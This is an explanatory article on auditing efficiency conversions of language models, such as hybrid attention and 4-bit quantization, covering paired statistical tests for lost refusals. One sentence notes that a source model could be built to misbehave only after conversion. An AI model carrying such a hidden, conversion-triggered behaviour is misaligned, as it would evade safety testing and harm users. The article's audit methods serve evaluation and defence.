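# Auditing efficiency transformations of AI models, such as attention hybridization

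## How a trained model is made cheaper to run

An efficiency transformation, or conversion, turns a trained AI model (the source model) into one that costs less to run and is meant to behave the same (the converted model). Developers usually measure the abilities and test the safety of the source model, but people usually use the converted model, which can behave differently. Engineers can convert a model by replacing part of its attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the words before it. They can also store the model's numbers at lower precision, delete some of those numbers, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

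### Tokens, weights and layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The computation uses weights, which are numbers that developers adjust during training and then keep fixed. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) starts with an example in which an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give an output of 1.0. Real models have billions of weights, and some have trillions, arranged in layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion weights at about two bytes each and takes up 159.4 gigabytes, but Rose does not consider it a big model.

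Most current language models are Transformers or close descendants. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The weights take up the same amount of memory however long the text is, but attention also needs memory that grows with the length of the text.

### Full attention and its growing cache

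For each token $t$, an attention layer computes three vectors (lists of $d$ numbers): a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query serves as a search term, the key as a label, and the value as the content filed under that label. The layer gives every token $i$ up to and including $t$ a score $s_{ti}$, turns the scores into shares $a_{ti}$, and adds up the values in those proportions to get its output $o_t$:

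$$s_{ti} = \frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ti} = \frac{e^{s_{ti}}}{e^{s_{t1}} + \dots + e^{s_{tt}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

The product $q_t^\top k_i$ is large when the query matches the key. The exponential makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. The division then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of all the values so far. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 5 and 0 before the exponential, the first gets about 99.3 percent of the weight. Because one token can dominate the average this way, the layer can retrieve a single name or number from a long document almost intact.

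The formula is called softmax attention, or full attention where it covers every earlier token. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. With each new token, the cache gains one key and one value for every attention head, and each layer has several heads working in parallel. Reading a prompt is even more demanding because every token is compared with every earlier one, so a prompt twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

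Sliding-window attention is the simplest way to make attention more efficient. It keeps the formula but restricts $i$ to the most recent tokens, say the last 1,024, so the cache stops growing at that length. The layer can't access anything older, except for some information that other layers have already carried forward.

### Linear attention as a running memory

Linear attention removes the growing cache by a change in the algebra, which Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, set out as follows. Replace the exponential $\exp(q^\top k/\sqrt{d})$ with a plain product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$, the feature map, is some function that turns one vector into another. Drop the division. The output becomes

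$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top \phi(q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top\Big)\phi(q_t)$$

No exponential now ties the query to each key, so the query comes out of the sum, and what stays inside the brackets does not depend on it at all. Call the bracket $S_t$. Writing $k$ and $q$ for the vectors after the feature map, and keeping their length at $d$, the layer needs only

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

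$S_t$ is a $d \times d$ table of numbers. Each new token adds its value-times-key table to $S_t$, and the software can then discard the key and value. The memory therefore stays the same size however many tokens the model processes.

Something has to give, and the equation shows what. Suppose a later query equals an old key $k_i$ exactly, and all keys have length one. The memory returns

$$S_t k_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i)$$

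The first term is the value we want. The rest is interference from every other token whose key overlaps with $k_i$, and it is guaranteed to be zero only if all the other keys are orthogonal to $k_i$. A $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. With $d = 128$, at least two of any 129 keys must overlap, and a long document has many thousands of tokens.

Newer versions manage the loss better without escaping it. The one that recurs most in this field, Gated DeltaNet, updates its memory by

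$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the model computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The factor $\alpha_t$ fades the whole memory a little. The bracket erases part of whatever the memory held under the new key before the new value goes in.

How much the loss matters depends on the task. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly converted two models of about three billion weights, varying how many layers kept full attention. On short commonsense questions, a single full-attention layer was enough to come close to the source model. On RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find things in long inputs, scores kept rising as more layers kept full attention. They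 saw the same difference with sliding windows, where a 16-token window was enough for the commonsense questions but RULER scores depended heavily on the window's length.

### Attention hybridization, step by step

The usual approach is a hybrid model, which keeps full attention in a minority of layers and uses linear attention or another form that takes less compute in the rest. *Who Asks, Who Answers*, an analysis from November 2026, traced a single lookup through such models and found that full attention retrieves the earlier token, but linear attention helps build the query that determines which token it retrieves. The layers therefore do not simply split the work by distance, with linear attention handling nearby tokens and full attention handling distant ones.

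A developer can train a hybrid model from scratch or convert a trained Transformer into one. The second method, called attention hybridization, is attractive because it needs much less training, typically under one percent of the original amount according to *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods* (Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues, 2025). Some training is unavoidable because no known feature map of finite size exactly reproduces the exponential in softmax attention, so the new layers start out as poor copies of the old ones.

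The first step is to choose which layers keep full attention. If 9 of a model's 36 layers are to keep it, there are 94,143,280 possible sets, far too many to try. Raje and colleagues keep it in every fourth layer. Li and colleagues first convert every layer to linear attention, then restore full attention to one layer at a time, train briefly, and measure how much closer the model's predictions come to the source model's. They keep full attention in the layers that help most. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, object that layers are not independent, since two that do the same job may each seem dispensable even though converting both does real damage. They give every layer a trainable number between 0 (linear) and 1 (full), train these numbers together with a penalty on their sum, and keep full attention where the numbers end up highest. Their selection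 uses 20 million tokens of training text. They report 20 billion for the one-layer-at-a-time method, although Li and colleagues report 5 to 6 billion. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), another paper from November, defines the best set as the one with the best task performance after retraining. Under that definition, a set that preserved every refusal would rank below one that lost some refusals but scored a point higher on arithmetic.

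Next, engineers train each new layer to match the one it replaces. The new layer inherits the old layer's weights for queries, keys and values wherever they fit. Both layers then process the same text, and training reduces the squared difference between their outputs while the rest of the model stays frozen. Li and colleagues use 100 million tokens for this step, as do Raje and colleagues. Raje and colleagues report that the model then produces coherent text that is inaccurate and off-topic.

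Small errors in 27 layers add up, so the last step trains the whole model against the source model. For each position in a text, both models give a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

Here $p_T$ is the source model's distribution and $p_\theta$ is the converted model's. If the source model gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2 while the converted model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Li and colleagues use 600 million tokens of generic web text for this step. Raje and colleagues use 900 million tokens from educational web pages, code and mathematics. They then add a stage of their own, in which the converted model generates 2 billion tokens and the source model provides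 the target for each one.

Benfeghoul and colleagues work with a different layout, which mixes the two kinds of attention inside each layer. A sliding window of softmax attention covers the last 64 tokens, linear attention covers all earlier tokens, and the layer averages the two outputs.

### What a 36-layer model saves

For a single attention head with $d = 128$, a full-attention layer stores a key and a value for each token, which is $2 \times 128 = 256$ numbers per token. A linear-attention layer stores one table of $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ numbers, however long the text is.

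At 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, the cache for 36 full-attention layers holds 1,208 million numbers. Converting 27 of these layers to linear attention reduces the total to 302 million for the remaining full-attention layers plus 0.4 million for the linear ones, almost exactly a fourfold reduction. The reduction is 3.4-fold at 1,000 tokens and disappears at 64, below which the hybrid needs more memory than the original. Raje and colleagues measured roughly a fourfold reduction in cache memory at 131,072 tokens in their own 36-layer conversions, and about twice the throughput when serving many users at once.

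### Which current models are hybrids

Hybrids are now common among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Sebastian Raschka sorts 138 entries in an online gallery of model designs. Of these, 23 pair linear attention with another kind of attention, 9 use Mamba or similar layers (which also carry a fixed-size memory), and 46 mix sliding windows with attention over the whole text. The categories overlap, and several entries can belong to one model family. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish layer counts.

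These figures do not separate models trained as hybrids from models converted afterwards. The distinction matters for an audit because a model trained as a hybrid has no full-attention original to compare it with. The layer counts below come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), which examines several of these families, and from Raje and colleagues.

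| Model | Cheaper layers | Full-attention layers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 linear | 15 | hybrid from the start |
| Kimi Linear | 20 linear | 7 | hybrid from the start |
| Kimi K3 | 69 linear | 24 | hybrid from the start |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40 sliding-window | 8 | hybrid from the start |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | 27 linear | 9 | converted from Qwen3-4B |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 linear, 24 sparse | none | converted from Kimi K3 |

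The last row shows that a hybrid can itself become a source model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, released K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that sparse attention replaced its 24 remaining full-attention layers. In this form of sparse attention, a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the layer ignores the others.

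Conversions also differ greatly in how much training they involve. Han, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Every Attention Matters*, converted existing Ling-2.0 models into two Ring-linear models and restored the models' abilities with 600 billion and 1 trillion tokens of further training. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists 600 billion tokens for Jet-Nemotron, a small model converted from Qwen2.5, but only 40 million for LoLCATs, a method that its developers applied to a model with 405 billion weights. At the upper end of this range, a change in behaviour could come from the new training text as easily as from the new attention.

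### Quantization and calibration data

Hybridization shrinks the cache and leaves the weights at about their old size. Quantization shrinks the weights, by rounding them. A weight normally takes 16 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different patterns, enough for the whole numbers from −8 to 7, so the method stores each weight as one of those and keeps a scale to turn it back into a fraction. With a scale of 0.1, four weights come out like this:

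| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored as | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.43 | −4.3 | −4 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |

The largest weight sets the scale, since 0.70 has to map to 7. If that weight had been 7.0, the scale would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have rounded to zero. Engineers therefore give each small group of weights its own scale, which takes a little extra storage. Rose's rule of thumb is that quantization makes a model four times smaller and twice as fast but reduces its accuracy by 5 to 10 percent.

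The effect of the rounding errors depends on the inputs. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1, the true result is 0.70 and the rounded weights also give 0.70, because the errors cancel. With inputs of 1, −1, 1 and 0, the true result is 0.86 and the rounded weights give 0.80. Storing the second weight as −5 instead of −4 would round that weight less accurately, but it would bring the second result closer to the true one, at 0.90. It would also lower the first result to 0.60.

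The method makes such choices using calibration data, a sample of text that is often a few hundred passages long. Engineers run the sample through the source model to record the inputs each layer receives. The method then picks scales and roundings that keep the layer's outputs close to the originals on those inputs. It preserves outputs less well on text unlike the sample, such as text in another language. Applying the same method to the same model with different samples will produce different weights, so the sample is part of the recipe, the full specification of a conversion, along with the method, settings, random seed and software version.

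### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights instead of rounding them. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights, on the theory that they contribute least. If it removed two of every four, it would set 0.12 and 0.31 in the table above to zero. Zeros scattered at random save little time because the chip still multiplies by them, so engineers prefer to put the zeros in a fixed pattern that the hardware can skip, or to remove whole attention heads or layers. Better rules also consider the inputs each weight multiplies, so they need calibration data. A lightly pruned model may need no further training, but engineers usually train a heavily pruned one further to recover lost performance.

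Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote, from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, or from its internal states. The student learns more per example from probabilities than from text. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the student can learn that the second was also a reasonable choice, which the text alone would not show. The last two steps of hybridization are also distillation, but the student starts with most of the teacher's weights. In ordinary distillation the student is a separate, smaller model, which may come from a different family and have its own learned behaviors before distillation begins.

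### Refusal rate and likelihood scoring

Tests of converted models often measure refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If a model declines 188 of 200 requests for help with something dangerous, its refusal rate is 94 percent. The figure depends on the list of requests and on how the tester decides what counts as declining. Some testers search the reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help", while others have a second model read it. Refusal rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

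Likelihood scoring is a way to mark multiple-choice questions, including the commonsense questions that Li and colleagues used. For each listed answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, then counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Some testing programs adjust for length so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Suppose the four listed answers have probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.004 and 0.001, and the first is correct. The model gets full marks, even though if it wrote its own reply, it would begin with one of the listed answers fewer than 4 times in 100.

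## The case for auditing the conversion, and the objections to it

Suppose a source model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests. A developer rounds its weights to 4 bits, and the resulting build refuses 92 percent. Two auditors can correctly report different results for this build because they are answering different questions. One checks it against a 90 percent standard and passes it. The other compares it with the source model and reports that the conversion lowered the refusal rate by seven percentage points, so harmful requests now succeed eight times as often.

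### The two audits defined

Write $M$ for the source model, $T$ for the recipe and $T(M)$ for the build. Let $g$ be a measurable behaviour, such as the refusal rate on a fixed list of requests. A fixed-model audit tests whether

$$g(T(M)) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a standard that someone set without reference to $M$, in a law, a contract or a company policy. The auditor could run the same test on a model of unknown origin.

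A conversion audit starts from a difference:

$$\Delta_{s,c}(M) = g(T_{s,c}(M)) - g(M)$$

The subscripts $s$ and $c$ stand for the random seed and the calibration data. Both are technically part of the recipe, but the auditor varies them while holding the method and settings fixed, since otherwise the result covers only one choice of seed and data. The auditor measures $\Delta$ for the build being audited and records which answers changed, then checks whether $\Delta$ stays small for other source models, seeds and calibration samples. Finally, the auditor tests whether the new parts work as claimed, usually by component ablation, which means switching a part off to see what the model loses. If a hybrid scores about as well with its linear attention switched off, as one hybrid model did, then the linear attention contributes little to the score.

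An audit of the conversion and an audit of the converted model cannot replace each other. If the source model refuses 70 percent of harmful requests and the converted model refuses the same 70 percent, the conversion passes its audit, but the converted model still fails a 90 percent standard.

| | Fixed-model audit | Conversion audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | one finished model | the recipe and the builds it produces |
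| Baseline | an outside standard | the source model |
| Access needed | queries to the build | queries to both models, the recipe, and weights for ablation |
| What a good result licenses | "this build meets this standard on tests like these" | "this recipe changed this behaviour by less than this margin, over the models, seeds and data tried" |

Safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use, can already include claims of the second kind. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a pattern for systems that keep changing, which includes "marginal" claims that compare a new configuration with the previous one.

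### What the auditor needs to see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as token probabilities, and may let the evaluator train the model further. White-box access gives the evaluator all of the internals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to interview staff and see material outside the model, including incident reports, decision logs and internal risk assessments. The recipe is the most important outside material for auditing a conversion.

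How much an auditor can claim depends on the level. Vauban's *What Changes When Models Are Changed?*, a page from a small open-source auditing project, matches kinds of access to kinds of claim. Applied to conversions, the idea looks like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, build only | run tests | how the build behaves, with nothing about change |
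| Black-box, both models | compare answers prompt by prompt | how much behaviour changed |
| Grey-box, both models | compare token probabilities | shifts too small to alter an answer yet |
| White-box, both models | switch parts off | what each new part contributes |
| The recipe, and the means to run it | make more builds | whether the result holds beyond one build |

To move from the first row to the second, a developer only has to keep the source model available under the same settings. The last row looks harder to reach. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Conversion recipes should be less sensitive when they use published methods, as many quantization recipes do.

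### Why results for the source model do not carry over

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that, in evaluation generally, two well-supported claims may not together support a third. Conversions are a clear example of this. Suppose good evidence shows that $M$ refuses harmful requests, and separate evidence shows that an assistant with that refusal rate is safe to offer to the public. These findings do not show that an assistant running $T(M)$ is safe, because the refusal rate was measured on $M$. Reynolds observes that this gap is easy to miss because the developer tests "the model" and the deployer uses "the model", so readers assume that both are the same model.

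Several companies may stand between a foundation model and its users. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, list quantization among the mechanisms that lie between them, along with system prompts, filters and tools. They find that current audits mostly test either the foundation model alone or the finished application. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of ways to rearrange a model's numbers before rounding them, warns that safety results from a full-precision model do not automatically transfer to a low-bit version. Researchers in that field optimize for task accuracy and text prediction, and neither measure is sensitive to the behaviours that safety tests target. The survey found no work on how the choice of rearrangement affects safety.

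These are accidents, but someone can also build a source model that misbehaves only after conversion. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) notes this risk for quantization.

### One recipe, many builds

A developer usually tests one build. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured how much such a build depends on chance. The experiment compared GPTQ and AWQ, two popular ways of rounding weights to 4 bits, on four models and two benchmarks, for a total of eight comparisons. For each of five seeds, Singh drew 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from one collection of web text and gave both methods the same passages. In five of the eight comparisons, which method scored higher depended on the passages drawn.

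Builds of the same model could differ widely. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the scores of five GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B spanned 6.4 percentage points. An auditor who tested only one build could have described it correctly without learning how much the five varied. The evidence from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is weaker because 1,000 questions were too few to separate most of the differences from noise. Both benchmarks measure accuracy, and refusal could vary more or less than accuracy does.

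### Looking where the recipe loses information

An auditor who knows how a model was converted can choose better tests. If the conversion introduced linear attention, the tests should include exact retrieval from long inputs, which was the weak point in Li and colleagues' conversions.

Rounding requires different tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had an AI judge rate answers from Qwen2.5-7B on a seven-point scale before and after several optimizations. Rounding the weights to 3 bits lowered the ratings by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, probably because some tokens matter more than others. An answer is still usable if a conversion turns a comma into a semicolon, but one changed digit can make a whole calculation wrong. Early exit, which skips the later layers for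 some tokens, did far worse. One configuration lost 0.7 points on English prose, which might seem acceptable, but the number of multi-step problems it solved fell from 19 of 27 to 6.

The recipe also shows what its designers were trying to maximize. Cen and Alur recall that around 2017 Facebook's ranking of news posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. An audit of the objective might have made it justify the weighting sooner. Similarly, if a conversion recipe picks its full-attention layers purely by task performance, there is good reason to test refusals, though the choice does not prove that the conversion will weaken them.

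### What pairing detects

The source model is also useful as a measuring instrument. In a paired comparison, the auditor gives both models the same prompts and counts the answers that change in each direction. Suppose the list has 1,000 harmful prompts, with these results:

| | Build refuses | Build complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source refuses | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Source complies | 10 | 40 | 50 |
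| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The refusal rate fell from 95 to 93 percent. To see whether that could be chance, let $b = 30$ be the refusals lost, $c = 10$ the refusals gained and $N = 1{,}000$ the number of prompts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give the variance of a paired difference, which leads to a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 - 0.0004}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0063$$

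A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so the build's refusal rate has fallen by between about 0.8 and 3.2 points.

Now suppose the auditor kept only the totals, 950 and 930, and treated them as coming from two separate sets of prompts. The standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0106$$

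and the interval runs from about −4.1 to +0.1. It includes zero, so the auditor can no longer rule out that nothing happened. The models gave exactly the same answers in both analyses. The second one threw away the knowledge of which answers belonged to which prompts, and it would need nearly three times as many prompts to match the precision of the first.

The 960 prompts on which the models agreed don't show whether the conversion made the model better or worse, so the comparison depends on the other 40. If the conversion were harmless, each of those 40 answers would be as likely to change for the better as for the worse, and 30 or more would change for the worse about once in 900 trials. Quinn McNemar published a test based on this principle in 1947. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended question-by-question comparison for language models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM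 Evals* (2025) found that it can detect differences several times smaller. Kübler and colleagues used a one-sided version of McNemar's test on converted models and could attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation.

Pairing also reveals changes that leave the totals the same. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those 145, the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a small test, 17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right. Likewise, a build could refuse 30 fewer requests about weapons and 30 more about fraud, and its overall refusal rate would stay the same.

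Another argument for auditing the conversion is that an AI judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Kaplan (2026) makes this argument in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

These comparisons require everything except the conversion to stay the same. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent on identical output. Even when Kübler and colleagues reran an unaltered model, or moved it to other hardware or software, between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of its scores flipped. So 40 changed answers in 1,000 would not be alarming by themselves, and the evidence of harm is their lopsided split of 30 to 10. Auditors can measure the background rate of changes with a null conversion, which is a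 change expected to leave behaviour alone.

### Ruling out a loss of 3 points

The auditor now knows that the build lost refusals. To decide whether the loss is small enough to accept, the auditor needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they agree in advance to tolerate. If the margin is 3 points, the build passes only if its whole interval lies above −3.

The build fails the test because the 95 percent interval reaches −3.2, beyond the 3-point limit. Such tests usually use a more lenient 90 percent interval, which leaves a 5 percent chance of error on the side that matters. That interval runs from −3.04 to −0.96, so the build still fails, though narrowly. The best estimate is a loss of 2 points, but the data do not establish that the loss is under 3.

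More prompts could settle it. Adapting Singh's formula to a one-sided margin $m$, with a true loss of $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the paired differences, the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of passing is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\,\sigma}{m - \delta}\right)^2$$

If the true loss is 2 points and answers change at the rate seen here, $\sigma$ is 0.199 and $n$ is about 2,450. If the conversion caused no loss and the same share of answers changed, an $n$ of about 275 would be enough. The required $n$ grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

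The outcome of an audit can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which stands until someone produces enough evidence against it. If the auditor presumes that nothing changed, a developer can pass by running a test too small to detect a change. Kaplan's study of behavioural drift included a set of 35 harmful requests, on which the smallest detectable shift was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. A finding of "no significant change" on such a set would be weak evidence that the model's behaviour had stayed the same. Requiring the developer to show that any change falls within a set margin reverses the presumption, so a small test counts against the developer.

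Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents that a compressed model was practically equivalent to its original. None set a numerical margin in advance or included question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. The claims may well be true. Of the 11 that reported enough to assess, 10 used enough questions to support a margin of 2 points. But Singh had to choose that margin and estimate from other models how many answers had changed.

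No formula gives the acceptable margin. If a service receives a million harmful requests a month, a drop of 3 percentage points in the refusal rate means answering 30,000 more of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on what users are asking for.

### What twenty clean builds show

The same caution applies when counting builds. Suppose an auditor runs the recipe 20 times with different seeds and calibration samples, and every build passes. If a fraction $p$ of all builds were faulty, the chance of drawing 20 good ones would be $(1-p)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

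$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

so a failure rate of up to about 14 percent remains compatible with a perfect record. Bringing the limit down to 5 percent takes 59 clean builds, and 1 percent takes 299. Even these figures assume that the auditor's draws resemble the ones developers will make, and that the test catches every faulty build. Twenty builds from one source model also reveal nothing about a second source model.

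### Is it enough to test the final model?

Cen and Alur make the best argument for stopping at the fixed-model audit. One training procedure can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who sees only the procedure can catch obvious flaws but cannot tell how the system will behave. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the trained model, and find that only access to the trained model shows which of the possible models is in use. Reynolds cites a case where judging by procedure failed. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

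This argument is correct but incomplete. Reviewing the conversion procedure can't replace testing the converted model, and an audit without that test would be worthless as evidence about behaviour. But by the same argument, if one procedure yields many models, a pass covers only the model tested. A developer who reruns the procedure with new calibration text has an untested model.

Neumann and Singh also point out that testing a finished application as a whole shows the outcomes but not what caused them, which makes it hard to decide who should fix a problem. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves a simple version of this. If a model gives each possible next token $w$ the probability $P(w)$, software can make the system produce exactly any other set of probabilities $Q(w)$ that uses only tokens the model could already produce. It does this by adding $\log(Q(w)/P(w))$ to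 each token's score before picking one, which the exponential turns into multiplication by $Q(w)/P(w)$. A different model that produces $Q$ with no adjustment looks identical from outside. A drop in refusals at a commercial service could therefore come from rounded weights, a new system prompt or a different sampling rule, and the outputs alone cannot identify which. Running the source model through the same service with the same settings isolates the contribution of the weights.

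The objection holds for some buyers. A hospital that downloads one build, never remakes it and has a good test for every behaviour it cares about can do without a conversion audit. The last condition is hard to meet, because people write tests only for behaviours they have thought of. A comparison with the source model can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, provided the prompts happen to elicit it.

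### Are the effects too particular to certify any recipe?

The evidence for this objection is strong. In Kaplan's study of optimizations, the same 3-bit method lowered scores by 0.7 points on Alibaba's Qwen model and 1.8 on Meta's Llama model. Qwen's drop was 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. In Singh's results, the effect also depended on which passages happened to be in the calibration sample. A sceptic could fairly conclude that effects can be attributed only to individual builds, not to recipes.

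That conclusion rules out certifying a 4-bit method as safe for all models, because nobody has the evidence and perhaps nobody ever will. Audits are still useful because they show how much the losses vary. A developer who learns that a method degraded one model two and a half times as much as another has a reason to test every new build thoroughly. If the losses had been similar across many models and draws, lighter testing might have been defensible.

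Kaplan found that damage depended on the subject matter in both companies' models, although the amount of damage differed. Findings like this can help auditors choose tests for a third model, even if auditors cannot use them to predict its score.

Reynolds wants evaluators to state exactly which unobserved cases a result extends to, and under what conditions. A claim such as "On these four models, with five draws of English web text each, refusals fell by less than 2 points" is narrow enough to check and refute. Conversion audits will be better at rejecting recipes than at approving them, because one bad build disproves the claim that a recipe is harmless, while twenty good ones do not prove it.

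### Does it cost too much?

Whether repeating a conversion is practical depends on how much training it needs. Rounding weights to 4 bits needs little or no training, so making 20 builds is practical. The Ring-linear models took 600 billion or 1 trillion tokens of training, which is too much to repeat 20 times. For conversions on that scale, the objection holds only for the check over seeds and data. The auditor can still compare the one build with its source and test its new parts.

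Testing takes less work than it first appears. Across Singh's collection, pairing cut the number of questions needed to certify equivalence by a factor of about 4.2. But high precision still takes many prompts. Kaplan used 220 to measure quality to within about 0.11 points, and calculates that 70 would give 0.2 points and about 1,100 would give 0.05.

Kübler and colleagues saved more by dropping questions whose results were unlikely to change. They ran the unconverted model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and removed the 5,604 whose result never varied. The remaining questions included 86 percent of the changes caused by a 4-bit conversion and 89 percent of those caused by an 8-bit cache. This shortcut looks risky for refusals, because it would remove requests that the unconverted model refuses ten times out of ten, and those are the refusals an auditor would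 most want to know had been lost.

Auditors also need not repeat everything after each change. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, links each piece of evidence to the components it depends on. In its made-up example, a major change of model invalidates one test result, requires a review of a monitoring exercise and does not affect a measurement that never involved the model. Reynolds similarly asks for new evidence about outputs after a material change, without a full repeat. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to specify the model version it covers and the changes that would require re-evaluation, but they acknowledge that there is no consensus on that threshold. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of provider-hosted models, suggests that the organization using the model record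 which version answered each request and start a new audit when the provider announces a replacement or the model's fingerprint changes.

The easiest contribution would be for developers to publish question-by-question benchmark results for both the source model and the build. Singh estimates that the results for a benchmark of a few thousand items fit in a file of a few megabytes. With those results, anyone could run the paired test without querying either model, although the test's relevance to users would still depend on a chain of custody linking the tested build to the one in service.

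## A hybrid model whose linear attention did almost nothing

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) used their LoLCATs method to convert trained Transformers of up to 405 billion weights so that every layer combines a short sliding window with linear attention. The largest converted model matched or beat its source model on five of six benchmarks. In October 2025, Benfeghoul and colleagues switched off the linear attention in models converted this way, and the average scores hardly changed.

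### How LoLCATs converts a model

For token $t$ and a window of $w = 64$ tokens, a LoLCATs layer computes

$$o_t = \frac{\gamma \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d}\, -\, c_t}\, v_i \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{t-w} \phi_q(q_t)^\top \phi_k(k_j)\, v_j}{\gamma \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} e^{q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d}\, -\, c_t} \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{t-w} \phi_q(q_t)^\top \phi_k(k_j)}$$

The first sum in the numerator gives the last 64 tokens their softmax weights. The second gives every older token an approximate weight through two feature maps, $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$. The constant $c_t$ keeps the exponentials from overflowing. The window and the linear attention share a denominator, so increasing one's share of the output reduces the other's. If the window's terms in the denominator add up to 9 and the linear terms to 1, linear attention contributes a tenth of the total weight. The learned parameter $\gamma$ shifts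 this balance. The linear sums are empty for the first 64 tokens of any text, so the layer computes ordinary softmax attention for those tokens.

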